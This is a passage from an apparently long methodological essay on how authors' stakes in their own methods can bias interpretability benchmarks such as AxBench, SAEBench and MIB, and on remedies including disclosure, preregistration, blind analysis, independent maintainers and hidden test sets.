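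A benchmark is of little use if nobody can improve on the existing scores, and a new method that beats the old ones shows that improvement is possible. On AxBench, the older single-direction methods all steered poorly, but ReFT-r1's score showed that a single direction can do much better.

Existing methods, like new ones, can often show that a task has room for improvement. Prompting's score already proved this for the steering task, so Wu and colleagues needed ReFT-r1 only for the narrower claim about single directions. Data with known answers can show it too. On SynthSAEBench's artificial data, simple classifiers trained on labelled activations beat every SAE. The classifiers had labels that SAEs don't get, but their score proves that the information is in the activations.

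When benchmark authors enter their own method, they also test the benchmark's code, because they know how the method should behave and will investigate a score that looks wrong. But they may fix the bugs that hurt their method and never notice the ones that help it. Random controls and cases with a known perfect answer can reveal both kinds of bug. Chanin found a serious fault in SCR by scoring a perfect SAE, which required no new method.

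People who understand a problem well enough to build a good benchmark often have good ideas for solving it. If they were banned from doing both, some would leave the benchmark to people who know less. This argument from expertise is harder to answer, but it only justifies letting the same people do both, which they could do in separate papers.

Some authors may also have added a method because they thought reviewers wanted one. In *Ten Simple Rules for Reducing Overoptimistic Reporting in Methodological Computational Research*, Boulesteix (2015) partly blames editors and referees who reject sound studies because the new method isn't vastly better than the old ones. She writes that as long as they do this, authors, "possibly also including ourselves", will have to be somewhat over-optimistic.

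This pressure should now be weaker for benchmark papers. NeurIPS (2026), one of the largest machine-learning conferences, has a separate track for evaluations and data sets, and states in its call for papers that submissions "need not introduce a new model or outperform prior work". It still accepts papers that combine a benchmark with a method. For example, in its advice on choosing a track, it assigns a paper that defines a new measure of fairness and also provides an algorithm to improve results on it to the evaluations track.

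A new method therefore belongs in a benchmark paper if it supports a claim that existing methods can't. ReFT-r1 passes this test for single-direction steering, but not for detection, where DiffMean did just as well.

### Saying which methods are the authors' own

Van Mechelen and colleagues recommend that benchmarking studies disclose any vested interest their authors have in the methods compared. Boulesteix, who co-wrote those recommendations, had published ten rules three years earlier that did not include disclosure. Her rules are for papers that introduce a method, where the stake is obvious. Disclosure is more useful when the overlap in authorship is harder to see, as in SAEBench.

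A disclosure costs a few sentences. It doesn't prevent any kind of bias, but it lets readers calculate the chance share and tells them which design choices to examine. For RAVEL, it could read:

> Three of the eight methods in this comparison are our own. We introduce MDAS and MDBM in this paper, and Geiger, Wu and Potts helped invent DAS. MDBM extends DBM, which other researchers proposed. DAS and DBM train on the first half of our score, and MDAS and MDBM train on something close to the whole score. The SAE and PCA train on neither half. We finalized the score on (date) and started work on MDAS on (date). We tried (number) settings for each of our methods and (number) for each of the others.

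Only the benchmark's authors could fill in the dates and some of the numbers, and these would be the most informative part of the statement.

Authors can also publish the ranking with and without their own methods. For RAVEL, this is the result:

| Method | New entities (%) | Rank among all eight | Rank without own methods | New prompts (%) | Rank among all eight | Rank without own methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
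| MDAS (own) | 60.1 | 1 | – | 65.6 | 1 | – |
| DAS (own) | 56.5 | 2 | – | 57.3 | 2 | – |
| MDBM (own) | 53.7 | 3 | – | 53.9 | 3 | – |
| DBM | 52.2 | 4 | 1 | 49.8 | 5 | 2 |
| Adversarial probe | 48.8 | 5 | 2 | 50.9 | 4 | 1 |
| SAE | 48.6 | 6 | 3 | 46.8 | 6 | 3 |
| Replacing the whole activation vector | 40.5 | 7 | 4 | 39.5 | 7 | 4 |
| PCA | 39.5 | 8 | 5 | 39.1 | 8 | 5 |

Among all eight methods, MDAS wins on both new entities and new prompts. Without the authors' own methods, DBM wins on new entities and the adversarial probe wins narrowly on new prompts, so no outside method is clearly the best. This shows how much the main conclusion depends on the authors' own methods, though MDAS's win is still real.

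Removing a method from this table can't change the order of the others, because each method's score is independent of the rest. In benchmarks that use average ranks, it can. Suppose method A comes first on three of five tasks, B second and the authors' method last. On the other two tasks, B comes first, the authors' method second and A last. B then has a better average rank than A, 1.6 against 1.8. Without the authors' method, A has the better average, 1.4 against 1.6. Including the authors' method therefore changes which of the other two ranks higher, even though it comes last overall. Authors who use average ranks should recalculate them without their own methods, not just delete those rows from the table.

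The shorter ranking can still favour methods that resemble the authors' own. DBM trains on half of the RAVEL score, as DAS does, so it would benefit from some of the same design choices.

### What the main conferences ask benchmark authors to disclose

The current rules of three large machine-learning conferences differ mainly in how broadly they define a conflict of interest:

| Conference | What authors have to disclose | Where | Does the rule name a stake in a compared method? |
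|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS | funding, and financial relationships from the last 36 months | final paper | no |
| ICML | "financial or other substantive conflicts of interest" | to the programme chairs and integrity chair, with a brief statement in the final paper | no |
| ICLR | real or perceived conflicts, including competing interests | not specified | no |

None of these rules explicitly calls for benchmark authors to say which of the compared methods are theirs. ICML's *Peer-review Ethics* comes closest, because an author who helped invent the winning method could reasonably count that as a "substantive" conflict. But the rule appears under the heading "Financial conflict of interest", and its only example is a company that pays for research on its own product, so many authors will probably assume that it doesn't apply to them. The organisers could remove the doubt by adding this case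 as a second example. They are already revising other rules for the next conference, as Huang, Mairal and colleagues announced in *New Peer Review Policies for ICML 2027*.

ICLR's 2020 code of ethics is broad enough to cover an author's stake in a method, but it describes itself as a guide rather than prescriptive rules.

NeurIPS's *Funding Transparency Statement* defines competing interests as financial relationships. An author has to report a company's travel support, however small, but not that they invented the winning method. When NeurIPS assigns reviewers, it also counts academic ties, so a researcher can't review a paper by someone they have written a research article with in the last three years. The same researcher can still build a benchmark that ranks that co-author's method, or their own, without declaring the connection.

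Anonymous review makes the problem worse, because reviewers can still see same-paper overlap but not shared-author overlap, which is already harder to notice. NeurIPS requires benchmark papers to hide their authors' names from reviewers, and forbids reviewers to look for them. Authors must also cite their earlier work as if somebody else had written it. There are good reasons for these rules, since famous names might otherwise sway reviewers.

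ICML partly solves this by showing declared conflicts to its programme chairs, who may pass limited details to reviewers if doing so doesn't reveal who the authors are. A benchmark paper could also state only how many of the designs have an inventor on the team, such as five of seven. In a small field, even that might identify the team, but it would let reviewers work out how often one of those designs would win by chance.

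Besides anonymity, NeurIPS's mandatory checks for benchmark papers cover code and data documentation. These checks help other teams rerun a benchmark, but they don't cover how long the authors spent tuning each method. A careful reviewer can still raise the question, because NeurIPS also asks reviewers to judge the rigour of the evaluation setup.

### Fixing metrics and protocols in advance

Van Mechelen and colleagues advise researchers to choose their metrics before they compare methods. Researchers who plan to enter their own method should choose the metrics before they start developing it, because once they have seen how it behaves, they know which metrics would suit it. They also need to publish the choice with a date so that others can check the order. SAEBench's beta release provided such a date for the absorption metric. Without it, outsiders could not rule out that the metric came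 after the Matryoshka SAEs.

A metric fixed in advance may turn out to be faulty. Karvonen and colleagues changed their absorption metric after finding cases that it missed, and they were right not to keep the old version just because it came first. Authors in this position can publish the scores on both versions, which takes little extra work and shows whether the correction changed the ranking.

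Early metrics also make it easier to fit the method to the benchmark. Boulesteix therefore wants the final test to use data that the researchers don't examine until the method is fully specified. Jørgensen and Hansen similarly held back some of their forums for the test. But reserved data work only once, so if researchers adjust the method after seeing a disappointing result, they need new data.

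Boulesteix also recommends using several metrics, because a method is rarely best on all of them, which makes it harder for authors to exaggerate its performance. But each additional metric gives every method another chance to come first on something by luck. To limit this, Van Mechelen and colleagues suggest that benchmark authors state how important each metric is, as clinical trials do when they distinguish a primary outcome from secondary ones. If the SAEBench team had named two primary metrics in the beta, readers could have judged Matryoshka SAEs mainly on those two, instead of counting wins across eight.

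The same approach works for tasks. Boulesteix proposes that authors write down criteria for including data sets, such as their size or subject, and report the results for every data set that meets them. Van Mechelen and colleagues accept that inventors will want to show data on which their method does something useful, but ask them to disclose when they chose data for that reason. They also encourage inventors to include "foils", cases where the method fails. The chess model in the Matryoshka paper was a foil, though it would have been more useful in the main text than in an appendix.

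Authors can put all these choices in a protocol and register it by depositing a dated public copy before running the comparison. The protocol lists the tasks, metrics, methods and tuning budgets, along with the rules for handling failed runs and combining scores. Authors can still depart from it if they report the changes. Registration would remove most of the freedom that produced 288 rankings of the same 13 survival methods. Readers could also spot any extra variants by comparing the planned entries with the published ones.

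There is little direct evidence that registration works. The only registered study in the SMOTE review was also the only one to report that its new method didn't win, which could be a coincidence. Neither Boulesteix's ten rules nor the recommendations for cluster analysis include registration.

Registration is also awkward for a new benchmark, because authors often need to see scores before they know whether a task is any good. For example, a task can't separate the methods if they all score 99% on it, and this may not be obvious in advance. One solution is to develop the tasks with older methods on one language model, register the protocol, and then run the full comparison on another model.

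Even a protocol that is followed perfectly can't correct a mistaken belief about what matters. Someone who thinks absorption is the worst fault of SAEs will register absorption as the primary metric, and the result will be the same as without registration. A protocol also can't stop someone from running the comparison in private and registering it afterwards.

### Giving rival methods an equal chance

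To tune methods equally, authors first have to decide what should be equal. Van Mechelen and colleagues ask them to give each method the same prior information, a fair share of computing time, and the same amount of work on programming, fixing bugs and choosing settings. They acknowledge that computing time depends heavily on the quality of a method's code.

Giving every method equal computing can conflict with giving every method an equal number of trials. If each method gets 24 hours of computing, one that trains in an hour gets 24 trials and one that takes four hours gets six. If both get 24 trials instead, the slower method uses four times as much computing. Equal trials are probably better for limiting lucky wins, because every method gets the same number of chances at a lucky result. But a method with no settings to tune, such as DiffMean, gains nothing from either budget.

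The main drawback of equal tuning is the computing it requires. With 40 trials for each of SAEBench's seven designs, a team would have to train 280 SAEs for every combination of model, dictionary size and sparsity before it had a final result. The best evidence that this is worth doing is that Brigato and colleagues found forecasting models nearly tied after equal tuning, although new data sets may explain part of that result.

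Equal work on bugs is harder to measure, because nobody can predict how long a bug will take to find. A more practical rule is to require each rival method to reproduce one of its published results before it enters the comparison. This might have caught the problem with SSV's steering in AxBench.

Authors can also leave the tuning of each method to its inventors, who want it to win and already know how it works. They would send each team the code, some practice data and the same budget, then run the settings they get back on the test data. This reduces bias from tuning, bugs and unequal expertise.

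After AxBench was published, Arad and her co-authors got higher steering scores from SAEs than AxBench had reported, even before they filtered the latents. A more lenient judge could also explain the difference, so this is only weak evidence that researchers who are more sympathetic to a method get better results from it.

Inviting rivals takes time, and some inventors will have moved on or won't reply. The paper should name the methods whose inventors declined, or readers may assume that everyone approved the settings. If the inventors become co-authors, the overlap will look worse even though the comparison is fairer. When every method has an inventor on the team, the chance share is 100% because any winner will be an author's method, but the authors' interests partly cancel out.

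### Hiding the methods' names from the analyst

In a blind analysis, one member of the team replaces the methods' names with letters. Another decides how to treat failed runs, combines the scores and writes down which letter won. They reveal the names only after that. An analyst who doesn't know which letter stands for the team's own method can't favour it, even unconsciously, and has no reason to check its low scores more carefully than those of other methods.

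Nießl and colleagues' simulated researcher could favour a method only by knowing which one it was. This suggests that blinding could help, though the simulation didn't test it. Blinding adds little work if someone on the team can do the analysis without having run the methods.

Blinding comes too late to affect the choice of tasks or the tuning. It may also fail because experienced analysts recognise the methods. Anyone who has spent months on Matryoshka SAEs would probably identify them from their low absorption and mediocre reconstruction. Blinding is therefore more useful for comparing close variants of a design than very different methods.

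### Publishing the benchmark and the method separately

If the benchmark has its own paper, it can be published whether or not the authors' method wins. Readers can also judge the tasks and metrics before they know which method will benefit, as they could when NEMO's inventors published their benchmark first.

Putting the benchmark and the method in separate papers helps much less if the authors write both at the same time, because they can adjust either project in response to the other. Separating SAEBench from Matryoshka SAEs mainly made the overlap in authorship harder for readers to notice.

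Conference rules can discourage authors from presenting a benchmark and a method in separate papers. NeurIPS treats other submissions by an overlapping set of authors as prior work, and may reject both papers if publishing one would leave too little new in the other. The rule is meant for authors who divide one result into several thin papers. A benchmark and a method are usually different enough to satisfy it, but cautious authors might still combine them.

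ICML also treats concurrent submissions by overlapping authors as prior work, but authors must cite and discuss any that are closely related and give reviewers an anonymous copy. If they don't, the conference can reject all their submissions. When a benchmark and a method are under review at the same time, this rule shows reviewers a connection that anonymous review would otherwise hide. The rule doesn't help if the authors published the method a year earlier, because they must then cite it as if it were someone else's work.

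## Safeguards outside the paper: independent maintainers and hidden tests

After a benchmark is released, its maintainer decides which new results to accept, which scores to list for older methods, and when to correct or drop a faulty task. These decisions can change the ranking for years, even if the original paper was fair. An independent maintainer has no method in the benchmark and so has less reason to favour one. A hidden test set also helps, because people can't tune their methods to data they haven't seen.

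### What a maintainer decides

The steering leaderboard in AxBench's code repository shows how much small reporting rules can affect scores. In September 2025, Wu and colleagues listed a newer method, HyperSteer, in first place with an average of 0.917, ahead of prompting with 0.894. But HyperSteer's average covers only two of the four sites. On those two, prompting averages 0.903, which cuts the lead from 0.023 to 0.014. If ReFT-r1 were also averaged over just two sites, its score could rise from 0.543 to about 0.63. The leaderboard also includes the filtered SAEs, whose average leaves out every concept that failed the filter.

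The maintainers could have asked for complete results or listed the incomplete ones separately. They had a stake in this choice because Wu, Geiger and Potts co-wrote both the AxBench and HyperSteer papers.

A maintainer also decides which version of a baseline to keep. *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning* (Ritzert, 2026) describes a case from graph learning, which trains neural networks on graph-structured data such as molecules. The paper that introduced the LRGB benchmark gave a simple model, GCN, a much lower score than it can reach. In 2023, Ritzert and three co-authors tuned GCN better, and it took first place on one of the data sets. The low original scores had made graph transformers, a newer type of model, look like a bigger improvement than they were.

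Six of LRGB's seven authors had also proposed a graph transformer. Poor tuning is enough to explain the low scores, and the authors may not have noticed the problem. But as long as a benchmark's official table contains a score like this, later authors can copy it in good faith.

The power to retire tasks matters most for SAEBench. If its authors followed Chanin's advice and dropped SCR and TPP, they would be retiring two metrics they invented, and Matryoshka SAEs would lose two of their five wins. Two of these authors also have a stake in the Matryoshka design. The authors may still be willing to drop both metrics, but an independent maintainer wouldn't have this conflict of interest.

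### Who runs AxBench, SAEBench and MIB

In all three benchmarks, the original authors or their close colleagues hold most of these powers:

| Benchmark | Where the results are | Who controls them | How outsiders can take part | Hidden test set? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AxBench | code repository and website | Stanford's language-processing group, which includes most of the authors | propose a change to the table | no |
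| SAEBench | results browser on Neuronpedia | Neuronpedia's developers, who include SAEBench authors | run the public code themselves | no |
| MIB | leaderboard on Hugging Face | a small team that includes MIB authors | upload results for scoring | yes |

AxBench takes entries as pull requests, which are proposed changes that the repository's owners can accept or reject. They accepted an SAE entry from Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, who are outsiders, even though its results challenge the original paper. Concept detection seems to attract less interest. On Stanford NLP's *Concept detection leaderboard*, methods from the original paper still held the first twelve places in April 2026, perhaps because the scores left little room for improvement.

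SAEBench is more spread out. Its code is in Karvonen's personal account, while its results browser belongs to Neuronpedia, a website for exploring SAE latents. Three of the lead authors work at Decode Research, the organisation behind the site. Karvonen and colleagues designed one script to run every evaluation in one to two hours per SAE. Outsiders can therefore run the benchmark without permission, and several have published their own scores, but they need the site's developers to add those scores to the browser.

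SAEBench also recommends training any new SAE design at several L0 values alongside comparable baselines. This is good advice, but nobody enforces it, so someone can publish a single flattering comparison and still call it a SAEBench result.

MIB is the only one of the three with a hidden test set. Its leaderboard also needs regular work. According to the code history on mib-bench, MIB's page on Hugging Face, five contributors had made 108 changes by August 2025. The latest fixed the handling of submissions for the science questions and some inconsistent variable names. Even small fixes like these matter, because an error in how the leaderboard processes a submission could make a method lose its place.

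### What happened when MIB invited outsiders

In 2025, BlackboxNLP, a workshop on the interpretability of language models, used MIB for an open competition. The rules in BlackboxNLP's *Shared Task* (2025) let anyone enter and submit up to twice a week. Entrants developed their methods on public data, then uploaded their circuits or, for the second track, the trained function that converts activations into features. The organisers scored these submissions on the private test set.

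In the best-known task, the model must work out which of two people received an object. The private version uses names and objects that don't appear in the public data, so memorising the public examples doesn't help.

A limit on submissions is necessary because each score reveals a little about the hidden data. It also reduces lucky wins but doesn't eliminate them. One of MIB's tasks has only 50 private questions, so the score of a method that is right 80% of the time would have a standard error of 5.7 percentage points. The competition was open for eleven weeks, which allowed 22 submissions. If the errors were independent, the best of 22 equally good submissions would score about 11 points too high on average. Real submissions from one team resemble one another, so the effect would be smaller. The limit would work better if each team also had to name one final entry in advance.

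*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports that four teams entered ten methods. An outside team from Munich averaged the scores of several existing circuit-finding methods. In all three combinations of task and model that the team entered, its best version scored highest or tied for highest on the metric that rewards circuits for helping performance. Outsiders therefore improved on the MIB authors' methods within months, though partly by combining them.

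The organisers weren't fully independent, since four of the report's eight authors had also written MIB. Two of these four, Arad and Belinkov, also entered the competition. They and five colleagues describe their entry in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (Nikankin, Arad and colleagues, 2025). They kept an existing method's estimates of how much each connection matters but changed how they used those estimates to select connections. For example, they dropped connections whose estimated effect switched between positive and negative when they resampled the training data.

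Arad and colleagues credit this entry with "especially strong" scores on the metric that compares a circuit's behaviour with the full model's. Their own table gives a less flattering picture. Here are some of the private test scores, where lower is better:

| Task and model | Nikankin and colleagues | Best outside ensemble | EAP-IG-activations (from MIB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object, GPT-2 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
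| Indirect object, Qwen-2.5 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Multiple choice, Llama-3.1 | 0.45 | – | 0.13 |
| Easy science questions, Gemma-2 | 0.03 | – | 0.04 |

The organisers' entry came first or tied for first in four of the nine combinations it covered. But EAP-IG-activations, one of MIB's existing methods, beat it in four and had a better average score (0.04, compared with 0.08). Most of that difference comes from the entry's one bad result, with Llama. In their own paper, Nikankin and colleagues describe the benefit of their most compute-intensive step as modest.

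Nothing suggests that the team used the private data, and results like these make it unlikely. But people who had submitted an entry also wrote the official account of who did well, and neither paper mentions the overlap. This is a problem because a hidden test protects the scores but not their interpretation. The four organisers who hadn't written MIB could have scored the entry and written that account.

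### Challenges in which the organisers hold back the answers

The best-known model for hidden tests is CASP, a contest held every two years since 1994 to predict the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. Laboratories give the organisers the sequences of proteins whose shapes they have just measured or are about to measure. Any research group can enter, but it must submit its predictions before the shapes become public. Independent assessors then judge the entries without knowing which group made them.

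CASP separates the organisers from the assessors, so an organiser with a favourite method can't decide how well it did. In 2020, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 had a median score of about 92 out of 100, far ahead of every other group. The separation helped make this result convincing, because nobody could attribute it to DeepMind choosing easy proteins or tuning on the answers.

The DREAM challenges apply similar rules to other problems in biology. They are closer to interpretability because in some of them teams must explain a system, not just predict what it will do. In one challenge, teams used measurements of gene activity to work out which genes control which others. The organisers compared the answers with known interactions in bacteria and yeast, and with a simulated network in which they knew every connection. None of the more than 30 methods tested was best on every data set. A combination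 of all the teams' answers was more reliable than most individual methods.

DREAM doesn't completely exclude methods that its organisers helped invent. In the gene challenge, the organisers ran several established methods alongside the teams' entries, including ARACNE, which DREAM's co-founder Gustavo Stolovitzky had helped develop. SAEBench has the same kind of author overlap, but DREAM's hidden answers left much less room for favouritism, and ARACNE didn't win.

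MLCommons, a non-profit consortium of companies and universities, ran a contest for algorithms that train neural networks. The organisers measured how quickly each algorithm brought several networks to a fixed level of performance on the same hardware. Every entrant in one division got the same tuning budget, while in the other any tuning had to be done by the algorithm itself. The organisers picked some variations of the tasks only after entrants had submitted their code, which made it risky to fit an algorithm to the published tasks.

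The working group's chairs and their institutions could not win prize money, but their entries could still appear in the ranking. This is a sensible compromise for a field with few experts, because readers can see how good the organisers' methods are and know whose they are. Ten teams submitted 18 algorithms. The winner of the first division, announced in 2024, trained networks about 28% faster than the organisers' baseline, and the winner of the second was about 8% faster. These gains are easier to believe than the much larger ones inventors often claim for new training algorithms.

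### Does a maintained leaderboard improve the baselines?

A good leaderboard should also make it harder to compare a new method with an outdated score, since anyone can look up the best result so far. Ritzert used language models to collect 27,723 results on 111 data sets from 885 peer-reviewed papers on graph learning. In 67.1% of the papers, at least one method had a significantly worse score than an earlier paper had published for the same method and data set.

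The problem looks less common when we count results instead of papers. Ritzert found that 16.8% of the results he could compare were significantly worse than an earlier one. But the differences were often large. In 38.5% of the cases he analysed, the better score would have closed at least half the gap between the reported score and the best score of any method.

The share of papers with an outdated score was lower for the Open Graph Benchmark (OGB), which has a manually maintained leaderboard. This is consistent with leaderboards helping but doesn't prove that they do. The share was also lower for LRGB, which Ritzert attributes to the benchmark being fairly new. A new benchmark has had less time to accumulate better scores that an author could miss.

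OGB also differs from older benchmarks in providing standard data splits and scoring code, which make results from different papers agree more closely even if nobody looks at the leaderboard. Researchers who choose OGB may be more careful than others. Measuring the leaderboard's effect would require comparing the same benchmark before and after it got a leaderboard, or adding leaderboards to randomly chosen benchmarks.

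The 67.1% figure also has a weakness, because Ritzert didn't correct for the number of comparisons. If a paper contains 20 independent comparisons and none of the true scores differ, at least one score will be significantly worse at the 5% level about 40% of the time. Chance can't easily explain the 16.8% of individual results, because only about 2.5% should be significantly worse by chance if each is compared once. But a method with many published scores is compared more than once, which raises the number of false alarms.

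Ritzert also treated methods with the same name as the same method, although one team's GCN may have extra components. When neither paper reported how much its scores varied between runs, he counted any difference as significant.

Errors in copying are a smaller concern. In a check of ten papers, 99.2% of the results that the language models extracted were right, though the models found only 63.9% of all the results. Ritzert built the study around his own automated leaderboard, so he has an interest in showing that the field needs one. His figures are still good evidence that authors often use weak baselines, whether or not a manual leaderboard would fix the problem.

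### Money, expertise and abandoned benchmarks

Maintenance needs funding, but funders tend to prefer new projects. Even CASP, whose best-known winner led to a Nobel Prize, came close to running out of money in 2025 when its grant from the US National Institutes of Health ended. In the same year, Meta closed Papers with Code, which had been the largest collection of machine-learning leaderboards. A small interpretability benchmark maintained by a few volunteers, often doctoral students who will graduate, is more fragile than either.

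An abandoned benchmark can be worse than none, because its ranking stays online after the methods and models it covers are out of date. Independent maintainers may be more likely to abandon a benchmark than the people who created it. AxBench brings attention to its authors' work, which gives them a reason to keep it running but also makes them less neutral.

Finding maintainers with enough expertise is another obstacle. A maintainer who doesn't understand SAEs may accept a comparison at very different L0 values or fail to notice that an entry leaves out the hardest concepts. But a software engineer without deep knowledge of the methods can do much of the work, such as running submitted code, keeping the test data private and recording changes. Specialists are needed mainly to choose the tasks and settle disputes.

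### Why hidden tests are harder for explanations

Hidden tests work in CASP, the protein structure prediction contest, because laboratories can measure a protein's shape. There is no comparable way to measure which concepts a language model uses, so a hidden test set often just applies an imperfect metric to unseen examples.

In the second track of the MIB competition, a team extended DAS with functions that aren't limited to straight directions in activation space. On the task of changing a city's continent in Llama, the team's two methods raised the average success rate from 75% to 83% and 84%. These results use data from a public benchmark, and success on private data would rule out simple memorisation. But Arad and colleagues warn that such flexible functions can find almost any feature, including ones that the model doesn't contain. The method may compute the continent itself instead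 of finding where the model stores it. Testing on new cities wouldn't expose this error, because the method could compute their continents too.

A control task like CausalGym's would be more useful here, as would a model whose workings the organisers already know. Casper tried the second approach with two small networks he had trained to follow secret rules. *Takeaways from the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges* reports that researchers recovered the first network's rule. For the second, they explained how the network worked but didn't find the rule, and Casper accepted this "with some reservations". His decision was reasonable, since a network may not have learned the rule its trainer intended, but it shows that even a secret answer doesn't always settle whether an explanation is right.

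The organisers can avoid some of this difficulty by building the mechanism into the network, as InterpBench does, or by generating artificial activations from known features, as SynthSAEBench does. NeuroMIB's *Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark* combines artificial data with hidden information about their causes. It uses EvalAI, an existing competition platform, so its developers don't have to run their own scoring website. However, a method that works on artificial systems may still fail on real language models.

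### When the maintainer acquires a conflict

A maintainer can start out independent and later depend on the people whose methods appear in the ranking. Chatbot Arena began as a project by Berkeley researchers who had no large commercial model to promote. It became so influential that a high rank was valuable publicity for an AI company.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) criticised the operators of Chatbot Arena for allowing private testing and unequal access to data. The researchers found that Meta had tested 27 private variants before it released Llama 4. They also estimated that OpenAI and Google had each received about a fifth of all the data from users' comparisons, while 83 open-weight models together had received about 30%. More data lets a company train its models on the kinds of questions that the site's users ask.

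The operators replied that their policy on private tests had been public for a year and that any developer could use it. They called the simulation flawed and disputed several of the numbers. They also said they published a score only for the model a company released, so a company couldn't just advertise its highest test score.

Having users rate the released model afresh addresses part of the criticism, because a score that was high by luck will fall. But a company that tests 27 variants can still release the one that this site's users like best. Allowing every team to test many variants doesn't help them all equally either, because few can afford to train 27.

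Several of the critics worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the site, so they weren't neutral. In May 2025, after the dispute began, the operators' new company announced $100 million in investment, and it later started selling evaluations to AI developers. This gave the operators a financial reason not to upset the companies they ranked, though it doesn't show that they favoured any customer.

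Private scores can also have a legitimate use, because developers need to find bugs before they publish. *Multimodal Evaluation of Russian-language Architectures* (2025) describes a benchmark that keeps each score private until the developer asks to publish it. Experts then check the log files before the score appears. This check prevents false scores, but developers can still choose which scores to publish. A maintainer could limit this selective reporting by publishing the number of private attempts next to each public score.

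### What a small field could manage

Interpretability probably can't support a permanent organisation like MLCommons, and requiring maintainers to be experts with no method of their own would leave very few candidates. It is more realistic to divide the maintainer's powers so that nobody makes decisions about their own method. Inventors could help choose the tasks before a round begins, but someone without an entry would hold the test data and run the code. If an organiser entered a method, the leaderboard would label it as an organiser's entry, and another organiser would score it and write about it.

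Most of these safeguards would cost little. BlackboxNLP already has a venue, entrants and a working hidden test, and could have applied such a rule in 2025 without hiring anyone. AxBench could also add a hidden test fairly cheaply. Training data costs less than one cent per concept, so data for 500 new concepts would cost under $5. Generating test texts and having a language model judge the steered outputs would cost more, and the organisers would need computers to train each submitted method on the new concepts. A yearly round with 50 or 100 concepts would be enough to detect differences as large as the one between ReFT-r1 and DiffMean.

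A yearly round also has an advantage over a permanent leaderboard because the organisers can replace the test data each time, so old submissions reveal less about the next test. If nobody volunteers one year, earlier results remain valid for their date and aren't presented as a current ranking.

For existing results, independent reruns may be a better use of time than more leaderboards. BlackboxNLP's *Call for Papers* (2026) announced a special track on whether interpretability results are reproducible and reliable. The reading list for the accompanying challenge (BlackboxNLP, 2026) includes *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, one of the attempts to improve SAEs' scores on AxBench. For such a track, a team could rerun ReFT-r1, DiffMean and a properly scaled steering vector on the same concepts with the same judge. This would take a few weeks and no long-term commitment, and a workshop that invites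 replications would give the team somewhere to publish even if the rerun confirmed the original ranking.
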